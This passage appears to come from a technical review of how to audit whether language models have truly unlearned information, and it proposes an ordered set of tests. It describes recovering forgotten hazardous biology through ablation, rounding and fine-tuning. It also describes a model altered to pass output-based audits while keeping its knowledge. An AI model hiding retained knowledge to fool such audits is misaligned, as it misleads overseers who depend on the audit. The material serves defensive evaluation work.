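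I(Y; B) = information only in B + information shared by B and U

The first part counts as unlearned knowledge and the second as residual knowledge. To estimate residual knowledge, the researchers train a linear probe on the final layer of each model and require the two probes to make the same predictions. They then subtract the probes' average loss from the entropy of Y. If half the texts are in the forget set, the entropy is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.6 bits leaves 0.4 bits of residual knowledge.

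For Llama on TOFU, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO, 0.08 after RMU and 0.002 in a model retrained without the forget set. Across three model families, residual knowledge correlated with the success of fine-tuning and direction ablation at 0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

However, the probes predict membership in the forget set, not the answer to any question, and one can be recoverable when the other is not. RMU showed the least residual knowledge in all three families. Yet direction ablation fully restored knowledge of hazardous biology in one RMU model, and 4-bit rounding restored most of the forgotten TOFU answers in another RMU model.

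The estimates are also inconsistent with the equation above. I(Y; B) depends only on the original model, so the two parts should add up to the same total for every unlearning method. For Llama they add up to 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 bits with RMU, a discrepancy larger than most of the differences in residual knowledge between methods. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a high value is a useful warning. They suggest that a value near zero could certify unlearning, but a lower bound near zero is compatible with any amount of remaining information.

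### Measuring how the weights have changed

Ataee and Triantafillou's framework, TRIAGE, looks at the weights' sensitivity instead. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the prediction loss over a set of texts. The result is large if small changes to that weight would strongly affect predictions on those texts. With F as the list of these sensitivities, the measure is

shift = ‖F_after − F_before‖ / ‖F_before‖

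Suppose two weights have sensitivities of 4 and 3 before unlearning and 4 and 0 afterward. The shift is 3/5, or 60%.

TRIAGE computes the shift for the forget set, for neighboring material that the model should keep, and for general text. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU produced shifts of 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%, so it affected neighboring material almost as much as its target. DPO affected neighboring material more than twice as much as its target, though accuracy on neighboring subjects fell by only 6.6%.

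The researchers then fine-tuned 11 unlearned models and measured how much accuracy they recovered on the hazardous questions. Models whose weights had changed more in their sensitivity to the forget set tended to recover more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. If a large shift meant thorough removal, they would have recovered less. The exceptions were models that unlearning had severely damaged, which recovered almost nothing but had also lost their general abilities.

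Part of the correlation probably reflects how much accuracy each model had to regain. Three of the 11 had barely changed and had lost almost no accuracy. The collapsed models lost 55.1% of their original accuracy and ended at the 25% expected from guessing, which implies a starting accuracy of about 56%. By that estimate, RMU lost about 27 percentage points and regained 27, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU lost about 30 and regained 30. DPO had the largest shift among the five models that changed without collapsing, but it had only about 5 points to regain. An auditor might forecast recovery about as well from the drop in accuracy alone.

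The shift also changes under the rescaling of queries and keys that Rosati and colleagues used. In the earlier two-weight example, rescaling changed the gradients from 2 and 2 to 0.25 and 16, which is a shift of more than 4,000% by this measure, even though the two models behave identically. Balancing the matrices first would remove this problem. Ataee and Triantafillou do not present a large shift as proof of removal, and they recommend TRIAGE for choosing which models need further tests.

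### Certifying without a retrained reference

For large models, an auditor will rarely have a version retrained without the forget set. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied what an auditor can still certify without one. They used 45 settings, with five runs for each of nine small models. In each setting, they taught a model eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep, and trained a reference model on the same data without the four to forget. They could then check whether the reference itself passed each test.

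The first certificate had three conditions. The model had to appear ignorant of the forgotten facts, its loss on the retained facts had to be at most 0.5 nats, and after relearning the forgotten facts it had to make nearly the same predictions as the original model. Only 3 of 820 unlearned models met all three, but the limits were too strict for this to be strong evidence against unlearning. The reference model, which had never seen the forgotten facts, met all three conditions in just 1 of the 45 settings, and even the original model, trained on all eight facts, exceeded the loss limit for retained facts in 41.

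Comparing models on familiar wordings was misleading in the other direction, because it made knowledge look erased when some remained. Some unlearned models closely matched the reference on the wordings used in training. But on new wordings of the forgotten facts, their loss was 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned, which corresponds to about 17 times higher probability.

A different test held up better. It needs some invented facts of the same kind that no model has learned, and the model as it was before it learned any of the facts. For every fact, the auditor computes

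Δ = loss in the unlearned model − loss in the earlier model

Suppose a forgotten fact had a loss of 8 nats in the earlier model and has 5 now, while a never-learned fact went from 8 to 7.8. The change in loss, Δ, is −3 for the first fact and −0.2 for the second, which suggests that the model still knows something about the first. If the forgotten facts rank significantly lower on Δ than the never-learned ones, the model fails the test. On new wordings, the test rejected the model that knew the facts in all 45 settings and accepted the reference in 44.

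The number of comparison facts limits what the test can detect. With four forgotten and four never-learned facts, there are 70 possible orderings of the two groups, so the p-value can't go below 1/70. Testing 20 models at a combined error rate of 5% requires a p-value of 1/400 or lower, so no model could fail, however much it remembered. With 16 never-learned facts there are 4,845 orderings, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models. Adding comparison facts takes little work because the auditor only has to run the models on them.

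Passing still does not show that a model has forgotten the facts. In only 28% of the models that passed, the difference between how the model treated forgotten and never-learned facts was within the variation between retrained references. That variation is large. In the typical model family, two references differed by less than 0.93 nats on 90% of facts, but in one family that limit was 2.92 nats.

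Yang and Yeung also tried to fool their tests by taking a model that knew the facts and subtracting 10 from the scores of the correct answer tokens. In 12 of 45 settings, the altered model passed every test that relied on outputs. Probes should still detect the knowledge, because the subtraction happens after all the activations are computed and leaves them unchanged, and this is a good reason to keep probes in an audit.

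The comparison with never-learned facts is unreliable when the forgotten facts are guessable. On TOFU, the retrained reference had a loss of 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten questions, compared with about 8 on new ones, so even a model that had forgotten the facts perfectly would appear to remember them. The test rejected all the unlearned models. Yang and Yeung prove that, under certain assumptions, an auditor without the reference can reliably pick an adequately unlearned model only if the available measurements determine the reference's loss.

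### When answers seem to reveal hidden knowledge

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and after unlearning, a fact may disappear from the answers but remain in the thinking. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether this difference measures what the weights still hold. They taught DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the biographies of 60 invented authors and trained it to repeat each biography in its thinking. Each biography had a distinctive sentence, called a canary. They then applied NPO to the answers only, gave the model the first six words of each canary, and checked where the full sentence appeared.

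The canary appeared in 83% of the thinking passages and 60% of the answers, a gap of 23 points. Replacing the thinking with a short neutral line that did not contain the canary lowered its rate in the answers from 60% to 37%, also 23 points, although the weights stayed the same. In a second training run the gap was 18 points, and the same replacement raised that rate from 68% to 100%. Changing the context had at least as large an effect as the gap that supposedly showed hidden memory, and the direction of the effect differed between the two runs.

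The gap also depends on formatting. A Llama version of the model often left out the marker that ends its thinking. Counting these replies entirely as answers gave a gap of −92 points, while counting them entirely as thinking would have given +92.

Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that the gap neither proves nor rules out retained memory. That seems right, but what the model wrote in its thinking is better evidence than the gap. One prompt named an invented author and asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "The Crimson Tide of Calabar was". In its thinking, the model gave the novel's publication year and the prize it had won. The prompt didn't contain those details, so they almost certainly came from the weights, even if the model was only reciting a trained formula. Running the same prompts on a model that had never seen the biographies would show how much a model could guess without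 them.

A model may have learned its recovered answers from the test itself, as Phi-1.5 learned about the invented authors from fine-tuning. Relearning attacks raised accuracy on a forgotten class from zero even in image classifiers that Dehghani and colleagues had retrained without that class. Recovery is evidence of hidden knowledge only if it clearly exceeds what a model without the knowledge would achieve under the same treatment.

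### An order of tests

Before starting, an auditor needs facts that are hard to guess, similar facts that the model never learned, the original model and, if possible, a retrained reference. It also helps to test models in which the auditor has deliberately hidden the facts, to measure how often each test misses them. If a test catches all 45 such models, its miss rate is below 6.4% with 95% confidence, provided the 45 are independent. If they are variations on nine models, the limit is closer to 28%. Both figures apply only to the kinds of hiding that the auditor tried.

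In the table, knowledge "appears" if the model does clearly better than the reference. If there is no reference, knowledge "appears" if the model does clearly better on the forgotten facts than on comparable facts it never learned.

| Test | Claim if the knowledge appears | Claim if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vary the wording, language, context and answer format, and sample repeatedly | Users can get the knowledge from the model | The model did not reveal it on these prompts |
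| 2. Train new probes and written-answer decoders on the same prompts | The activations contain it | These decoders could not read it from these activations |
| 3. Delete directions, round the weights or prune them | The weights contain it | These edits did not restore it |
| 4. Fine-tune on unrelated text, then on independent facts of the same kind | The weights very probably contain it | It did not return under this training |
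| 5. Fine-tune on the forgotten material itself | An attacker can restore or reteach it at this cost | This attack failed within this budget |

The tests run from easiest to hardest to interpret. Prompts and probes don't change the weights, and the edits in the third test change the model without teaching it any facts. Fine-tuning can teach it facts, so those results need the most controls. The first two tests are worth repeating after each edit, because a lookup that was blocked may now run.

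Which tests a developer needs depends on what they want to claim. If users will see only the model's outputs, the first test matters most, and knowledge that no prompt can elicit may be acceptable. If anyone can download the weights, all five tests matter. A developer who claims the knowledge is gone from the weights has to run at least the first four, and a clear positive in any of them refutes the claim.

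If no test finds the knowledge, the auditor can report which prompts, decoders, edits and training runs were tried, and how often the same tests detected knowledge hidden on purpose. These results support only the claim that the model resists those attacks. To say that the weights hold no trace of a fact, the auditor would need other evidence, such as training records showing that the model never saw the fact or anything that implies it.
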